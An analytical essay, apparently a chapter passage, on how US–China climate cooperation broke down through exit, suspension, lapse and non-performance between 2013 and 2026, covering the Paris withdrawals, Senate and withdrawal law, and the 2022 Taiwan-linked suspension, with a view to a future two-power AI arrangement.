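# The fragility of US–China climate cooperation, and what it implies for a two-power AI arrangement

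## What the two governments built on climate, and the ways it can stop

The United States and China emit more greenhouse gas than any other two countries. Since 2013, their governments have issued joint statements on climate change, set up two working groups and maintained intermittent contact between climate envoys. A change of American president and a dispute over Taiwan have each broken off that contact, and the two governments have resumed it twice. Any understanding between them on advanced AI would face the same elections and disputes, so the climate record is worth examining before asking how far it applies to AI.

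### The treaty system

The joint work takes place under a set of treaties that nearly every country has joined. The parent treaty is the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which has 198 members according to Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law programme (Harvard EELP). It sets a general aim of keeping greenhouse gases from building up to a dangerous level and establishes a process for further negotiations, but it puts no binding cap on any country's emissions.

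The members meet every year in a numbered Conference of the Parties, or COP. COP26 met in Glasgow in 2021, and COP31 met in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026. A COP decides by consensus, so a minority can stop a text that the rest would accept. At Antalya the chairs proposed an overall political statement that did not mention fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that this left the proposed pact with no standing. Xinhua's *Extended COP31 concludes in Türkiye without overarching deal* (2026) reports that the conference did take narrower decisions, including one on a just transition.

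Under the Paris Agreement, which the COP adopted in 2015, parties aim to hold the rise in average global temperature well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to keep it to 1.5°C. Each party sets its own target, known as a nationally determined contribution (NDC), rather than being assigned a share of the necessary cuts, and files a new one with the UN every five years. Parties are legally required to have a target, report on their progress and take measures aimed at meeting it. Missing the target is not in itself a breach of the treaty, and there is no penalty for it.

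### Why these two countries

China produced 29.5% of the world's greenhouse gases in 2025 and the United States 11.1%, according to EU data in Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026). India was third with 8.3%. The shares vary somewhat with what is counted. Rhodium Group's *Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2025) puts China at roughly 26% of net emissions in 2024 and the United States at 12%. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts China at 32% of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels alone. A climate treaty without these two countries would leave out well over a third of greenhouse gas emissions on either the EU or the Rhodium figures. The United States has also emitted more over its history than any other country.

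The two governments also had a political reason to cooperate. China had long held that, as a developing country, it owed no binding emissions cuts, while American politicians argued that cuts at home were pointless unless China also made them. According to the online magazine ChinaFile, these positions held up the global talks while China grew into the world's largest emitter. Neither government could easily move first, and only the two of them could arrange to move together.

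### What they built, and whether it bound anyone

The two governments began by creating a Climate Change Working Group in a joint statement of 13 April 2013 (Xinhua, *Joint China-US Statement on Climate Change*, 2013). It was led by Todd Stern, the American climate envoy, and Xie Zhenhua, a vice chairman of China's planning commission. The group was to review existing cooperation, find new areas for it and report to the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the high-level talks the two governments were due to hold that summer. In June, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached an agreement on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases with a very strong warming effect. WRI's *STATEMENT* (2013) places this agreement between the group's founding and its first projects, which followed on 10 July. IISD (2013) lists five projects: cleaner heavy-duty and other vehicles, smart grids, carbon capture,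 emissions data, and energy efficiency in buildings and industry. These arrangements required officials to meet and plan, but did not require either country to reduce its emissions.

The *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change*, issued on 12 November 2014, set out an emissions target for each country and an energy target for China. The United States "intends" to cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, with best efforts to reach 28%. China "intends" its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, with best efforts to peak earlier, and to raise the share of non-fossil energy to around 20% by the same year. Unlike the American target, China's emissions target set only a date for the peak and no limit on its height. Still, China had never before agreed to a peak, as the White House's *FACT SHEET* on the announcement pointed out. The two governments also extended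 a joint clean energy research centre to 2020 and agreed to put equal money into a carbon storage project in China.

The 2014 announcement was a political statement, worded in terms of "intends" and "best efforts", and it was not legally binding. Its effect was on other countries. ChinaFile argues that China made an exception to its developing-country position by pledging alongside the United States, and so opened the way to the Paris Agreement. Wang and Woodroofe (2021), in *ASPI Note*, an Asia Society briefing, call the three joint presidential statements of the Obama years (2014, September 2015 and March 2016) instrumental in securing the agreement. Both are observers' judgements, and neither shows that Paris would have failed otherwise. But the order of events is consistent with them, and the United States used its 26–28% figure from the announcement again as its target under the agreement.

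On 3 September 2016, in Hangzhou, Obama and Xi handed the UN Secretary-General the documents by which their countries joined the Paris Agreement. This step did have legal force. The agreement was to take effect 30 days after at least 55 countries with 55% of world emissions had joined, and United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesman for the Secretary-General* (2016) put the two countries' combined share at nearly 38%. Their joining brought the total to 26 countries and 39% of emissions. UN News (2016) reported that Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told the ceremony another 29 countries with 16% of emissions would be enough, and the agreement came into force on 4 November. It then required both governments to file a target, report, and file again. They owed this to all the parties, not specially to each other, and the treaty allows any party to leave one year after giving notice.

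The next two texts date from 2021, after Joe Biden had replaced Donald Trump as president and brought the United States back into the Paris Agreement, which Trump had left. John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, met Xie in Shanghai on 15 and 16 April. China and the United States' *China-U.S. Joint Statement Addressing the Climate Crisis* (2021), dated 17 April, restated the Paris temperature aim and said that both countries intended to produce long-term strategies for carbon neutrality by COP26 and to steer investment in developing countries towards low-carbon energy. The rest was mostly a list of subjects for further talks, from green hydrogen to shipping. The firmest line was that each country "will" carry out the reduction of HFCs under the Kigali Amendment, and any legal force behind that came from the amendment, a separate treaty instrument.

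In Glasgow, on 10 November 2021, the governments became more specific. The United States and China, in the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021), said that they intended

- to hold a meeting on methane in the first half of 2022, with a Chinese national plan on methane to follow before COP27;
- to file their targets for 2035 in the year 2025;
- to set up a new Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s, which would "meet regularly".

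China also said that it "will" phase down coal consumption during its 15th Five-Year Plan, which was stronger wording, but it did not say by how much. Harvard EELP notes that the declaration set no emissions ceiling for China and no timetable for cuts. Like the Shanghai statement, the declaration had no legal force of its own.

Of the five things the two governments built on climate between 2013 and 2021, only the joint entry into the Paris Agreement created legal duties. The other four were statements of intent that depended on both governments wanting to continue, so either government could abandon them without a formal procedure.

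### Four ways of stopping

**Exit** means leaving an agreement through its own legal procedure. The United States notified the UN on 4 November 2019 that it was leaving the Paris Agreement, and the withdrawal took effect exactly one year later. An exit removes the country's pledge, so its policies can no longer be measured against it. After the second American exit took effect in January 2026, UN analysts replaced the American pledge in their global totals with a projection based on current American policies. Largely for that reason, the gap between what countries pledge and what their policies deliver appeared to shrink, as Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) explains.

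**Suspension** is a declared halt to talks or joint work that leaves the underlying commitments in place. China suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022 in response to US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The Japan Times wrote that cooperation had come to "an abrupt halt". China remained a party to the Paris Agreement throughout and kept its target.

In a **lapse**, cooperation stops because nobody continues it. Nobody announces the end, so it is usually hard to date. The 2013 working group seems to have ended this way. In the White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016), the two presidents praised the group and looked forward to a summit of low-carbon cities in Boston in 2017. Trump's first term followed. By 2021 Biden had to "revive" the cooperation, in ChinaFile's word, and at Glasgow the two governments founded a new group under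 a new name.

**Non-performance** means staying in an arrangement without doing what one promised. The developed countries, including the United States, set a goal of mobilising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. They missed it, as Harvard EELP records, and at COP26 they promised the money again from 2023. No country had to leave the UNFCCC or cancel a meeting to miss the goal. Because the promise was collective, it is unclear which countries defaulted, or by how much.

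The four differ in whether a government announces the stop and whether the commitment survives it. Governments announce exits and suspensions, so these have dates. An observer has to infer a lapse or non-performance from what did not happen, so a count that relies on announcements will be too low. The categories can also overlap in a single episode. The trade paper Olive Oil Times reported in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* that the United States was absent from the COP for the second year running. It had therefore also missed COP30 in November 2025, so American participation lapsed about two months before the country's exit from the Paris Agreement took legal effect.

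### What fragility consists of

Calling such cooperation "fragile" can mean at least four things: that it stops often, that it stays stopped for a long time, that much of it stops at once, or that it is hard to restart. These can vary separately, so calling it simply "fragile" or "robust" hides the differences.

Frequency and duration are the easiest to tell apart. Suppose two channels each lose twenty months in ten years, one in a single break and the other in ten breaks of two months. On a random day, each has a one in six chance of being shut. But a channel is more likely to lose its staff and habits during the single long break, while the short breaks would mainly spoil any project that needs an uninterrupted year.

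Stops also differ in extent. The 2022 suspension halted talks between officials but left both countries' national targets in place. An exit from the Paris Agreement cancels a target, though it does not necessarily prevent the two countries' envoys from meeting.

Cooperation is easier to restart when only one government has to agree. The United States could rejoin the Paris Agreement on its own. Biden accepted the agreement on 20 January 2021, his first day in office, and membership followed 30 days later. Restarting a suspended bilateral channel requires both governments. After the August 2022 suspension, the envoys did not issue another joint statement until November 2023, at Sunnylands in California (United States and China, 2023). A commitment with more legal weight may therefore be slower to leave and quicker to rejoin than an informal one, at least for a government that wants to return.

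None of the four properties measures how valuable the cooperation is. A channel in which neither side promises anything difficult might last for decades without interruption.

### Dates, 2013 to November 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2013 | Joint statement creates the Climate Change Working Group | Xinhua |
| June 2013 | Obama and Xi reach an agreement on HFCs | WRI |
| 10 July 2013 | Working group starts five initiatives | IISD |
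| 12 November 2014 | Joint announcement of targets for 2025 and 2030 | United States and China |
| September 2015 | Second joint presidential statement | White House |
| December 2015 | COP21 adopts the Paris Agreement | White House |
| March 2016 | Third joint presidential statement | White House |
| 3 September 2016 | Both countries join the Paris Agreement | United Nations |
| 4 November 2016 | Paris Agreement enters into force | Harvard EELP |
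| 1 June 2017 | Trump announces withdrawal from the Paris Agreement | Harvard EELP |
| 4 November 2019 | United States gives formal notice | Harvard EELP |
| 4 November 2020 | First American exit takes effect | Harvard EELP |
| 19 February 2021 | United States rejoins | Harvard EELP |
| 17 April 2021 | Shanghai statement | China and the United States |
| 10 November 2021 | Glasgow declaration | Harvard EELP |
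| 5 August 2022 | China suspends climate talks | The Japan Times |
| 16–19 July 2023 | Kerry and Xie meet in Beijing | United States and China |
| 14 November 2023 | Sunnylands statement | United States and China |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump orders a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement | Harvard EELP |
| 7 January 2026 | Trump announces withdrawal from the UNFCCC | Harvard EELP |
| 27 January 2026 | Second American exit from the Paris Agreement takes effect | Harvard EELP |
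| 9–22 November 2026 | COP31 meets in Antalya and ends without an overarching deal | Xinhua |

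## Exit after a change of government: the American withdrawals of 2017 and 2025

The presidency has changed parties three times since the United States joined the Paris Agreement, and each time the new president reversed his predecessor's position on membership. Donald Trump took the country out, Joe Biden brought it back, and Trump took it out again. None of these decisions needed a vote in Congress.

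### Joining without the Senate

Article II of the US Constitution requires a president to win a two-thirds majority in the Senate to make a treaty. Barack Obama never sought that majority for the Paris Agreement. He joined by executive agreement, an international commitment that a president makes without a new two-thirds vote. This was not unusual. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate* (2026) cites a post by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, which says that the United States has entered more than 90% of its international agreements by means other than a Senate-approved treaty.

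Lawyers give two reasons why Obama could join the Paris Agreement without going to the Senate. Michael Gerrard, who directs a climate law centre at Columbia University, told Carbon Brief that Obama believed the agreement imposed no binding legal obligations on the United States and so did not require the Senate. This is too strong, because every party has a legal duty to file a target and report on it. The other reason, given by the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, a non-profit, is that the agreement elaborates the UNFCCC, which the Senate approved in 1992. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal from the U.N. Framework* explains that the convention has provisions on cutting emissions, reporting them and developing the regime further. On this reading, the binding parts of the Paris Agreement fill in duties the Senate had already accepted, and the new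 part, the size of the emissions target, is not binding. The argument probably works only while the target stays non-binding, so a president who wanted enforceable cuts would have had a much weaker case for leaving the Senate out.

By joining the Paris Agreement on his own authority, Obama avoided a Senate vote that he might well have lost, but later presidents could then leave on theirs. No Senate resolution or act of Congress required them to stay, so Trump needed nobody else's formal approval to withdraw. He only had to notify the UN.

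### What Article 28 delayed

The Paris Agreement slows a government's departure. The official notice of the second American withdrawal, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), reproduces Article 28, which sets two waiting periods. A party cannot give notice until three years after the agreement entered into force for that party. It then remains a member for one year after the UN receives the notice, or longer if the notice names a later date. The shortest possible membership is therefore four years.

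The agreement entered into force for the United States on 4 November 2016, so the earliest it could give notice of withdrawal was 4 November 2019. Trump announced the withdrawal on 1 June 2017, but had to wait almost two and a half years to give formal notice, which he did on the first day allowed. The exit took effect the day after the 2020 presidential election, which he lost. When he returned to office in January 2025, he did not have to wait. The United States had rejoined on 19 February 2021, so the three-year bar had expired eleven months before his inauguration. He ordered the withdrawal on his first day, and the UN received the notice a week later.

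| | First exit | Second exit |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement or order | 1 June 2017 | 20 January 2025 |
| Three-year bar expires | 4 November 2019 | 19 February 2024 |
| Formal notice | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 |
| Exit takes effect | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 |
| Days from announcement to notice | 886 | 7 |
| Days from announcement to exit | 1,252 | 372 |
| Return | 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside | None by November 2026 |

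The first exit took 880 days longer than the second, almost entirely because of the longer wait before notice. Without the bar on early notice, Trump could have given notice on the day of his announcement and left on 1 June 2018. The United States would then have spent 994 days outside the agreement before Biden rejoined it, instead of 107.

The protection given by the three-year bar on giving notice of withdrawal depends on when in a presidential term a country joins. US membership under Obama took effect 77 days before Trump's first inauguration, so the bar covered most of Trump's term. If membership had taken effect on inauguration day, the bar and the one-year notice period would have filled the whole term. Biden rejoined at the start of his term, so the bar had expired by the next inauguration. The same would be true of any agreement with these time limits, including one on AI. A president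 who signs early in a term would benefit from cooperation for longer but would leave the successor free to give notice at once.

In 2017, Trump could have avoided the Paris Agreement's three-year bar on withdrawal by leaving its parent treaty, the UNFCCC. The UNFCCC has the same two limits on withdrawal, but its three-year bar had expired long before. A party that leaves the UNFCCC also leaves the agreements made under it, as Carbon Brief explains, so giving notice under the UNFCCC would have ended Paris membership within a year. The Paris bar delayed the first Trump administration only because it chose to stay in the UNFCCC.

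### When the joint work stopped

In both cases, cooperation with China ended before US membership in the Paris Agreement did. The two governments issued no joint climate statement between September 2016 and April 2021, a gap of more than four and a half years. The United States was legally outside the agreement for only 107 days of that period. For the rest, it was a full party with a target on file, but the 2013 working group had still lapsed.

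Withdrawing from the Paris Agreement did not legally require the United States to end the working group's meetings. The group predated the agreement by more than two years and did not depend on it, so American and Chinese envoys could have kept meeting during and after the exit. But the group needed an American president who wanted the work done, and from January 2017 it did not have one. No treaty clause entitled China to a period of notice before the meetings ended.

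Some American engagement on climate continued between 2017 and 2020, mostly through multilateral bodies. Just Security describes the first Trump administration as remaining in the UNFCCC and participating constructively. The administration also kept a smaller presence in climate science. It cut American contributions to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, in 2017, and the United States later resumed them. The joint US–China clean energy research centre had a mandate that ran to 2020, but that does not show how much joint research took place. American and Chinese negotiators no longer had a programme of their own, though they could still meet in the UN talks, where each was one of nearly 200 parties.

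The break was wider in 2025. The United States remained a party to both the UNFCCC and the Paris Agreement throughout the year, but it sent no delegation to the UN climate meetings and failed to submit a mandatory report on its emissions. It also stopped contributing to the UNFCCC secretariat, which normally gets about 22% of its core budget from the United States. Paul Watkinson, a former French climate negotiator, told Carbon Brief that in some ways the country had already suspended its participation, so formally leaving would change little. The Chinese government seems to have reached the same conclusion before the exit took effect. NDTV's *At COP30 Summit, China Says US Will "Some Day" Return To Climate* reports that Li Gao, the head of the Chinese delegation, said at the summit in November 2025 that he believed the United States would come back "some day".

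A notice period keeps a country formally a member and its legal duties in force, but it cannot make officials attend meetings, so it does not protect a channel that consists of meetings. It gives some protection to a treaty whose main duties are to report and to file targets, though the United States also failed to report in 2025.

### Leaving the parent treaty

On 7 January 2026 Trump went further than in his first term and announced that the United States would leave the UNFCCC, along with 65 other international bodies. At first it was unclear whether he meant a legal withdrawal, because the memorandum defined withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation or funding, which a government can do without leaving a treaty. The United States removed that doubt by giving formal notice on 27 February 2026, with the exit to take effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*,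 2026). Schonhardt (2026), in *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty*, called the coming exit unprecedented, and Carbon Brief confirms that no other country has announced that it would leave.

Unlike the Paris Agreement, the UNFCCC went through the Senate, which approved it in 1992 with no senator opposed. Carbon Brief reports a 92–0 vote, while Just Security reports a voice vote. If Senate consent protected commitments from later presidents, it should have protected the UNFCCC.

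The Constitution sets out how the United States enters a treaty but not how it leaves one. The Supreme Court declined to settle the question in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), after President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan. Presidents have since withdrawn from treaties on their own, and the mainstream legal view is that they may do so if the treaty permits withdrawal and neither the Senate's resolution approving the treaty nor an act of Congress has restricted it. In 2023 Congress restricted withdrawal from NATO through a provision in the annual defence act for 2024. Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator and one of the main legal architects of the Paris Agreement, told Carbon Brief that Congress could in theory pass a similar law for the UNFCCC, but that this was politically unlikely and its constitutionality would be open to debate. Democrats won both chambers in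 November 2026, but they will take their seats only about eight weeks before the exit takes effect, and Trump can veto any bill they pass.

The Senate's unanimous vote for the UNFCCC did not stop a president from giving notice of withdrawal. A later president who wanted to return to the Paris Agreement would have to rejoin the UNFCCC first, because only its parties can join the agreement. Lawyers disagree on whether rejoining requires a new Senate vote, so the Senate might be able to block a return.

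Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that a future president could rejoin the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change without a new Senate vote, because the Senate's 1992 resolution authorised the president to make the United States a party and no later Senate has repealed it. An article in Just Security takes the same position, though its two writers are hardly neutral, as both had argued for it before. Oona Hathaway of Yale Law School calls the case "very strong" and points to precedents. The United States joined the International Labour Organization in 1934, withdrew in the 1970s and rejoined in 1980 without going back to Congress. It has also left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body, more than once.

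Joanna Depledge, who researches climate negotiations at Cambridge, disagrees. She told Carbon Brief that because the UNFCCC needed Senate approval, there is now no way back into the climate treaties. She adds that a future president could follow the treaties' rules from outside. Gerrard makes the safest point, which is that no court has ever tested whether the old consent still holds. Presidents have rejoined organisations in this way and nobody stopped them, but those precedents do not show what a court would do with a Senate-approved treaty if opponents sued.

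If Galbraith is right, a president who takes office on 20 January 2029 could file to rejoin the UNFCCC that day. The United States would become a party 90 days later and could rejoin the Paris Agreement 30 days after that, on 20 May. If Depledge is right, the president would need the votes of 67 senators. After the Democrats' landslide of November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said they would hold 56 seats in the next Senate, according to News' *America is not only back, we are all in* (2026), so eleven Republicans would have to join them. Just Security mentions two other routes, an ordinary act of Congress approving the return and the president's independent constitutional powers. An act of Congress would avoid the two-thirds requirement but would still need a friendly majority in both chambers.

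The second American absence from the Paris Agreement will last more than three years even on the optimistic view, since no one expects Trump to reverse himself, and on the pessimistic view it has no foreseeable end. A commitment that a president can leave alone but can rejoin only with the votes of 67 senators is worse off than an executive agreement, which a president can both leave and rejoin alone. Those who want an arrangement to survive an American election would do better to ask Congress to limit withdrawal than to consent to entry, although a court might not uphold such a limit.

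### What research on turnover would have predicted

Political scientists had studied this kind of reversal before the Paris Agreement existed. Democracies can replace their leaders easily, which keeps those leaders accountable but may make foreign governments doubt that a promise will outlast the leader who made it. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, tested this worry on bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001. They examined whether a state was more likely to end an alliance before its scheduled date when a new leader drew support from different domestic interests than the previous leader had. Such changes made an early end more likely in nondemocracies but had no effect on its probability in democracies.

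The American record on climate appears to be the reverse of this. The United States, a democracy, left the Paris Agreement twice after changes of government, while China, which is not a democracy, stayed in.

*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) extended the test to votes in the UN General Assembly, economic sanctions and trade. *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (Mattes, Leeds and Carroll, 2015) had already examined the UN votes. The 2022 book covered countries with more than 500,000 people between 1919 and 2018. It found that democracies were at least as steady as nondemocracies, and often steadier, except in trade, where new supporting coalitions brought change in democracies too.

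*Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes 2023) gives two reasons for the general pattern. First, an American president needs about half of the vote, so two successive presidents will usually have many supporters in common and want many of the same things. A military ruler may depend on a very small group, and the next ruler on a different one. Second, democratic leaders who do want a change must get it past legislatures, officials and courts. Trump complained about NATO throughout his first term but never left it, and Congress voted overwhelmingly to support it. When South Africa's government wanted to leave the International Criminal Court, its courts decided that it needed parliament's approval first, and South Africa is still a member.

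Neither part of the explanation applied well to the Paris Agreement. American voters and parties divide sharply on climate policy, so the overlap between Obama's and Trump's supporters did little to preserve the policy. And because the executive agreement had left Congress out, the officials and legislators who might have slowed an exit had no formal means of doing so. If anything, the exits suggest the explanation is right that American commitments are steady when presidents share supporters and need other people's permission to change course.

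There are also reasons not to treat the exits as a strict test. The alliance study counted alliances that ended before their scheduled dates. The Paris Agreement has no end date, and the United States left it by the procedure it provides, so the withdrawals would not count as broken commitments in that sense. Two cases also cannot overturn an average over eight decades. And Trump ordered both exits, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a change of government from his own. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, an earlier climate treaty under the UNFCCC, is weak evidence that the pattern is not unique to him. Bill Clinton signed it, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001 after a change of party, although the protocol faced so much opposition in the Senate that Clinton had little prospect of ratifying it himself.

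Rice University's *Democracies have more consistent foreign policy than nondemocracies* quotes Leeds as saying, when the book came out, that Brexit and some of Trump's changes "may be exceptions". That view was reasonable after one withdrawal and one return, but on climate, at least, it is harder to defend after a second withdrawal and a notice to leave the parent treaty. Mattes warned in 2023 that if polarisation went far enough, a new administration might try to undo whatever the other side had done, whether or not this served its own supporters.

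### Punishing the leader instead of the country

If American governments keep reversing each other's decisions, other governments have to decide whether to blame the leader or the country. *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (McGillivray and Smith, 2000) argues that cooperation is sturdier when governments blame the leader.

Their model starts from a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period two countries either cooperate or defect. A country gets T if it exploits a partner that cooperates, R if both cooperate, P if both defect and S if it cooperates alone, with T > R > P > S. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much it values the next period relative to this one. Suppose that a single defection ends cooperation for good. A country that always cooperates receives R/(1 − δ) in total, and one that defects receives T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation then pays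 only if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, δ must be at least one half.

Now suppose that the partner refuses to cooperate only while the leader who defected is in office. Citizens can end the punishment by replacing that leader, at a cost K. If they keep the leader they get P in every later period, and if they replace him they get R, so replacement is worthwhile when

K ≤ (R − P)δ/(1 − δ).

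A leader who expects this will compare the one-off gain from defecting with the loss of office. If office is worth V per period, he cooperates when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + V).

With the same payoffs and V = 10, the threshold drops from one half to 1/11, or about 0.09, so even quite short-sighted leaders would keep their word. But both conditions have to hold, and at a δ that low, citizens will replace the leader only if K is at most 0.1. The result depends on elections burdening citizens very little relative to the value of cooperation.

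The events of 2020 and 2021 seem to fit the model. American voters removed the president who had left the Paris Agreement, his successor accepted it again on his first day in office, and within three months the Chinese and American envoys had issued a joint statement. China did not punish the new administration for what the old one had done. Li Gao took a similar tone at COP30, where he spoke of the United States as temporarily absent.

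Other parts of the record fit the model badly. Trump campaigned against the Paris Agreement and left it twice, but in the model an accountable leader does not defect, because he knows that voters will remove him for it. Americans disagree about what they want from climate cooperation, while the model assumes that all citizens of a country want the same thing. There is also little sign that voters punish a president for leaving. Vanguard's *Triumphant Democrats descend on COP31 snubbed by Trump* (2026) attributes the Republican defeat in the 2026 midterms largely to energy prices and the war with Iran.

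McGillivray and Smith also assume, in a footnote, that a leader who has lost office never returns. This assumption matters a great deal in the American case, although they call it a technical convenience of little substantive relevance, as it must have seemed in 2000. Replacing a leader restores cooperation in their model because the offender is gone for good. If other governments expect him, or someone who agrees with him, to return after four years, the restored cooperation is worth much less. With yearly periods and δ = 0.9, the largest loss that citizens would accept for a permanent restoration is 9 times the difference between R and P, compared with about 3.1 times for a restoration that lasts four years.

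### China, where the leader has not changed

Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, before any of the joint climate work in this record began. The United States has had three presidents in that time, and four changes of administration counting Obama's second term. China has remained in the Paris Agreement throughout. This is what we would expect if withdrawals follow changes of government, but it is weak evidence for that theory, because China has had no change of leader to show whether it would stay in the agreement after one.

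The alliance findings suggest some caution about what happens when Xi leaves power. Leeds and colleagues found that new supporting coalitions ended alliances early in nondemocracies rather than democracies. A successor from the same part of the Communist Party might change very little. One who relied on rival groups could change a good deal, and would face fewer institutional constraints than an American president. The date of the next American inauguration is known, but nobody knows when Xi's successor will take over. Chinese climate policy may therefore have been steady under Xi more because he has stayed in power so long than because China's commitments are reliable in general.

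The idea of punishing leaders is also difficult to apply to China. The advantage in McGillivray and Smith's model requires that citizens on both sides can easily remove their leaders. If one side cannot, the threshold for cooperation returns to its level in the ordinary game, which is one half in the example instead of 1/11. A quarrel with a leader who is hard to replace may also last as long as he is in power, because the United States cannot wait for a Chinese election to end it.

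Cooperation can also break down without a change of government. When China suspended climate talks in August 2022, both leaders in power at the time of the Glasgow declaration were still in office.

### Whether return is as cheap as exit

One could argue that an exit is little more than an interruption, because a country can quickly rejoin and raise its target. The United States had to give at least a year's notice each time it left, but rejoining in 2021 took 30 days. Two months later, the Biden administration set a new target of cutting emissions to 50–52% below the 2005 level by 2030, which was far more ambitious than the one Trump had abandoned.

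This reply was legally correct in 2021, but it is less so now that the parent treaty is involved. Its larger weakness is that it covers only what the returning country has to do. As Mattes points out, cooperation requires each side to do things it would not otherwise have done. Governments accept this because they expect the benefits to last. A joint project that repays its cost in three years makes sense with a partner who can be relied on for one presidential term, but a project that needs ten years does not, however quickly the partner rejoins.

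American politicians have twice had to reassure other governments about the country's commitment to climate action. In December 2019, a month after the first notice of withdrawal, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi led a delegation of 15 Democrats to COP25 in Madrid. "The United States is still in," she told reporters, according to HuffPost's *Congressional Leaders At UN Climate Summit*, and she called Congress's commitment "iron-clad". Senator Sheldon Whitehouse promised that the America of climate leadership would be back, and it did return, for a little under four years.

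At COP31 in November 2026, another delegation of Democrats, this time of 18, had to explain why other countries should believe the promise again. They attended as observers because the federal government had stayed away. According to Reuters' *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance*, Ansari recalled that Democrats had told partners Trump's first term was "an aberration" that would not recur, and that Americans had then elected him again. Representative Kathy Castor of Florida told AFP, in a report carried by Vanguard, that many allies thought the United States had not been "predictable or dependable". According to A News, Ansari spoke of "severe damage" to trust and accepted that a full return would have to wait for a Democratic administration in 2029. Representative Jared Huffman of California promised an official congressional delegation at the next conference,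 but it would still not take part in the negotiations between governments, as Inside Climate News' *Democrats Signal US Return to Global Climate Talks* (2026) explains.

These are the words of Trump's opponents, who have good reason to blame him and to call the damage severe. Statements by other governments would be better evidence of what those governments think, and the few available are milder. The environment minister of the Marshall Islands told reporters at COP31 that his country still looks to the United States for leadership. John Kerry, the former American envoy, said, according to Reuters, that some countries in the COP process that "haven't always behaved so well" are still allowed to return. Other governments would probably welcome the United States back in 2029, as they did in 2021. But they would know that the next presidential election was due in 2032, and the Democrats in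 Antalya could offer no assurance about what would follow it, because one party's promises cannot bind the other.

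## Linkage to other disputes: China's suspension of climate talks in August 2022

China suspended its climate talks with the United States in August 2022 because of a dispute over Taiwan. About a week earlier, Biden and Xi had personally endorsed their envoys' work, according to Thom Woodroofe, a former climate diplomat who contributed to China Dialogue's *Roundtable* on the suspension.

Linkage means making cooperation on one issue depend on the other side's conduct on another. The opposite policy, insulation, keeps cooperation on one issue going whatever happens on the others. American officials wanted to insulate climate cooperation and believed for a while that they had succeeded.

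### Offer, threat and punishment

A government can link issues in three ways. It can offer cooperation on one issue in return for a concession on another, which the other side can decline without being worse off than before. It can threaten to stop existing cooperation if the other side takes a particular action, though this works best when the threat doesn't have to be carried out. Or it can withdraw cooperation as punishment after the other side has acted. Punishment cannot undo the action, but it may affect the next one, because other governments will discount a government's later warnings if it doesn't follow through on earlier ones.

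Chinese officials used linkage in all of these ways between January 2021 and August 2022. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on January 28, 2021* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) records a vague offer, in which Zhao hoped that the United States would "create favorable conditions" for cooperation. In the same answer, he warned that no one should expect China's support while interfering in its domestic affairs. By the summer of 2022, the threat had become more specific. China's embassy in the United Kingdom, quoted by China Daily, said that China had "warned the US well in advance" that a visit by Pelosi would cause a crisis and disrupt cooperation.

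The suspension was punishment for Pelosi's visit. The visit was already over, and China's announcement did not say what the United States could do to restart the talks. The suspension also carried out China's earlier threat, though the embassy described that threat as one to disrupt exchange and cooperation in general.

### From Pelosi's visit to the suspension

Pelosi landed in Taiwan on 2 August 2022. China claims the island as its territory and had objected strongly to the trip. The next day she appeared before the press in Taipei with Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen (Nancy Pelosi's office, 2022). In Beijing, foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying promised a "resolute, strong, and effective" response, according to Xinhua's *China to take resolute, strong, effective countermeasures to safeguard sovereignty* (2022).

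China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs responded on 5 August with *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), a list of eight items under a short complaint about the visit. The last item reads, in full, "Suspending China-U.S. talks on climate change." The ministry used "canceling" for three military channels and "suspending" for climate and four kinds of law-enforcement cooperation, so it seems to have meant to leave room for the climate talks to resume. The list does not mention the Glasgow declaration.

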